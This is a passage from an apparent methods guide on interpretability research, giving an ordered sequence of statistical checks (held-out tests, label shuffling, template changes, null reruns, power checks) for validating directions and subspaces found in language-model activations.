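The last entry is "sometimes" because changing the prompts exposed the subspaces that Boundless DAS found in a random LLaMA-7B, but would probably not expose an arbitrary relabeling in a trained model.

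### An order for the checks

It makes sense to run the checks with the least compute first, because a failure can save the cost of the later ones.

1. Before the search, put related examples on the same side of the split and set aside a test set. Eftekharizadeh analyzed each test set only once.
2. Score the direction on the held-out examples. For an intervention, compare its effect with whole-state patching too.
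3. Keep the direction fixed and shuffle the test labels, if the statistic uses labels. Repeat any choice that depended on the test scores.
4. Try new templates, new subjects and, for steering, free-form output. Include cases where the most obvious confound points the wrong way.
5. Rerun the whole search about 20 times, with a scramble that matches the claim. If the reruns reproduce most of the effect, there is little reason to run more.
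6. If the result still stands out, continue to 199 reruns or use a sequential test, and report the share of the effect that the null reproduces along with the p-value.
7. If the result fails, find out whether the check could have detected a real effect. Luo and colleagues recommend testing directions with a known degree of alignment to see how much alignment the statistic can detect. For a probe, a researcher could add a small known signal to the activations of one class and repeat the test.

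A researcher who changes the search in response to any of these results needs fresh test examples and has to start again from the second step.
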